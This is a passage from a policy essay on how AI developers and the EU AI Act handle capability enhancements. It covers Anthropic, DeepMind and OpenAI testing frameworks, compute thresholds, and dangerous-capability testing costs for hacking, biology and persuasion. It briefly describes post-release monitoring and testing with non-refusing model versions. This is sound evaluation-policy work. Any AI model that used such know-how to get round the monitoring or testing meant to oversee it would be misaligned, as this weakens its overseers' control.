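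Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, instead requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover all its publicly deployed models and include evaluation results. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed.

In its regular reports, Anthropic can consider enhancements that other people have made since a model's release. The separate analyses are less suited to uneven gains, because a model that had improved in only one domain might not qualify if Anthropic judges "more capable" by overall ability. The policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Hacking and persuasion have no thresholds of their own, so a large gain in either counts only if it affects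 one of those risks.

Google DeepMind runs a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. Version 3.1 of its framework, published in April 2026, sets "alert thresholds" below the critical levels, to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next assessment. The company tries to test with appropriate scaffolds and inference compute. It may test more often or move the alert thresholds if progress makes its safety buffer inadequate. For most risks, it accepts that others may put significantly more effort into elicitation.

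When Google DeepMind post-trains a model again, it first checks whether the model's capabilities have materially changed. The check uses the model's size, its origin and its scores on general benchmarks, and the company may add light versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. Those extra tests should be routine, because general benchmarks could easily miss an update that improves only a model's hacking ability, and the company would then have no reason to start a full assessment.

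OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) treats one-time elicitation as a lower bound because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. OpenAI applies safety margins and has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. For manipulation, it expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release and considers its approach exploratory. Monitoring can reveal manipulation by users of OpenAI's own services, but not by someone running a downloaded copy of gpt-oss.

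OpenAI also tests more often than it used to. The company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company planned to combine cheap, scalable evaluations with less frequent, rigorous "deep dives".

OpenAI published new safety results when it updated two models in August 2026, and rated the new versions High in both hacking and biology. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update*, ChatGPT received new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, while the company's coding tool kept the July versions. Users could also choose how much effort the new Sol puts into an answer. A test result for "GPT-5.6 Sol" therefore means little without the month of the version and the effort setting.

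The definition of a threshold can include enhancements too. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its Critical level in cybersecurity. At this level, a model "with the right tools and access" can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Testing the model without tools could not show that it had reached this level. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had already begun rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, when Astra was close to the threshold.

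Flexible rules let companies use new methods, but they make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company has tested enough. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Companies could keep this flexibility and still publish, for each domain, the enhancements they used, the size of the buffer and the date of the next test.

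### How the EU treats models and those who modify them

Under the EU's AI Act, a model that can generate language, images or video normally counts as a general-purpose model if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The company that puts it on the market must then evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect it from theft.

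A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases. The Commission's test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even then, the new provider has to document only the modification. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other.

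The one-third rule doesn't apply to the original provider. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the guidelines by the law firm Orrick, explains that any later training by that provider, including fine-tuning, is part of the same model's lifecycle. The provider's duties therefore continue, and the Commission expects it to keep the documentation up to date.

Hardly any known enhancement uses enough training compute to make an outside company a provider. InstructGPT's fine-tuning took 0.31% of GPT-3's training compute, about a hundredth of what the rule requires, although it produced a CEG of over 3,900 in following instructions. Minerva's fine-tuning, the most compute-intensive in the 2023 review, took about 10%. Even the reasoning training that produced DeepSeek-R1 took about 20% of the pre-training compute, so an outside company could have done it without reaching the limit. Prompts and scaffolds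 take no training compute.

The Commission set the limit high so that companies could build on existing models without heavy paperwork. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), it expects few current modifications to reach a third of the original model's training compute, and whether a change is significant still depends on the individual case. A high limit is sensible for a customer-service chatbot, but compute is a poor guide to danger when a modification that uses little of it can remove refusals or greatly improve a model's hacking ability.

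The original provider of a model with systemic risk must still assess risks from the model's use as well as its development, which should include risks from tools and scaffolds that others are likely to add. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

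### Compute as a first filter

A compute threshold can also miss the original model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a cheap scaffold has a CEG of 10 in hacking. With the scaffold, the model hacks as well as a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and no scaffold, but the law doesn't presume systemic risk because the model's training compute is only a tenth of that. Similarly, with the help of a reward model, a model with 8 billion parameters matched a version of GPT-4o in persuasion.

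Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this. Regulators would have to set it at 10²⁴ FLOP to allow for a CEG of 10, and at 10²³ FLOP to allow for a CEG of 100. Training a model with a billion parameters takes roughly 10²³ FLOP, so the heaviest obligations would fall on many developers whose models pose little danger in any domain.

Even so, a compute threshold is worth keeping as a first filter. A developer can estimate training compute before a model exists, but can test for dangerous capabilities only once it does. Under the AI Act, providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. More pre-training also improves most capabilities at once and often makes enhancements work better. The largest training runs are therefore a sensible place to start looking for danger, and few companies can afford them.

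The AI Act lets the Commission correct the compute threshold's errors in both directions. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold lacks the capabilities the law presumes, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Because the Commission can designate a small model only if someone has noticed what it can do, regulators need a programme for testing models below the threshold, especially downloadable ones that do unusually well in a single dangerous domain.

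### Better tests

Evaluators should use the enhancements that work best in each domain. Hacking tests need large token budgets and repeated attempts, biology tests need web browsing and a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and persuasion tests need several prompts and real people. Evaluators should match the effort they expect from potential attackers, a sensible standard set by Anthropic's 2024 policy.

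Evaluators should also keep one simple setup the same from year to year. If the scaffold and budget change with every model, nobody can tell whether the model or the test setup improved. Evaluators can use the fixed setup to track models' progress and the best available setup to judge how dangerous they are now. In each domain, the difference between the two scores indicates how much enhancements add, which is the information needed to set buffers.

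AISI recommends publishing the limits set for every test, including tokens, turns, cost and time. Without them, readers can't distinguish a weak model from one that ran out of budget. It also recommends plotting the success rate against the budget. If the curve is flat at the limit, a larger budget probably wouldn't change the result much. If it is still rising, the score is a lower bound, and so is any time horizon based on it.

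Evaluators can use the cost per success to choose where to stop, and AISI suggests looking for the budget at which it is lowest. That budget is a better guide to what an ordinary criminal would spend than to what a government would. An attacker determined to get into one particular network may keep spending long after the cost per success starts to rise.

Evaluators should retest a model at regular intervals after release, and also when its developer updates it or someone publishes an important new enhancement. A short set of tests in each dangerous domain could show where scores have changed, so that evaluators repeat the expensive tests only there. The short tests must include some tasks the model previously failed, because tasks it already passes can't show an improvement.

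### What it would cost

All this testing would cost about $160,000, which is a lot for a university group but only 0.2% to 0.5% of the estimated cost of the compute for training GPT-4. This assumes about $10 per attempt, the average in AISI's hacking tests. A hundred tasks with ten attempts each would then cost $10,000, and using four scaffolds and repeating everything on four dates would multiply that by 16.

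Evaluators would find much larger token budgets harder to afford, since each further gain in hacking takes another doubling of the budget. If costs rose in proportion, a budget 25 times as large would cost about $250 per attempt. An attacker with one target could easily pay that, but an evaluator who needs a thousand attempts would pay $250,000 for a single scaffold. AISI suggests developing ways to predict the results of long runs from shorter ones. Evaluators would still have to check those predictions against some full-length runs, because models solved some tasks only late in an attempt.

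Staff time may be a tighter limit than money, as Anthropic found with its three-month schedule. Short tests in each domain would help, as would outside evaluators sharing tasks and scaffolds. Testing too little can also be expensive if developers compensate with large buffers. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% more compute. If an oversized buffer led a company to apply such monitoring a year too early, the monitoring could easily cost more than better tests would have.

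These replies are weakest for persuasion, because reliable tests need so many human participants. Companies could run large experiments once a year and monitor their own services in between. They can't monitor downloadable models this way, so for those they would have to rely on tests before release and on a buffer that nobody yet knows how to set.
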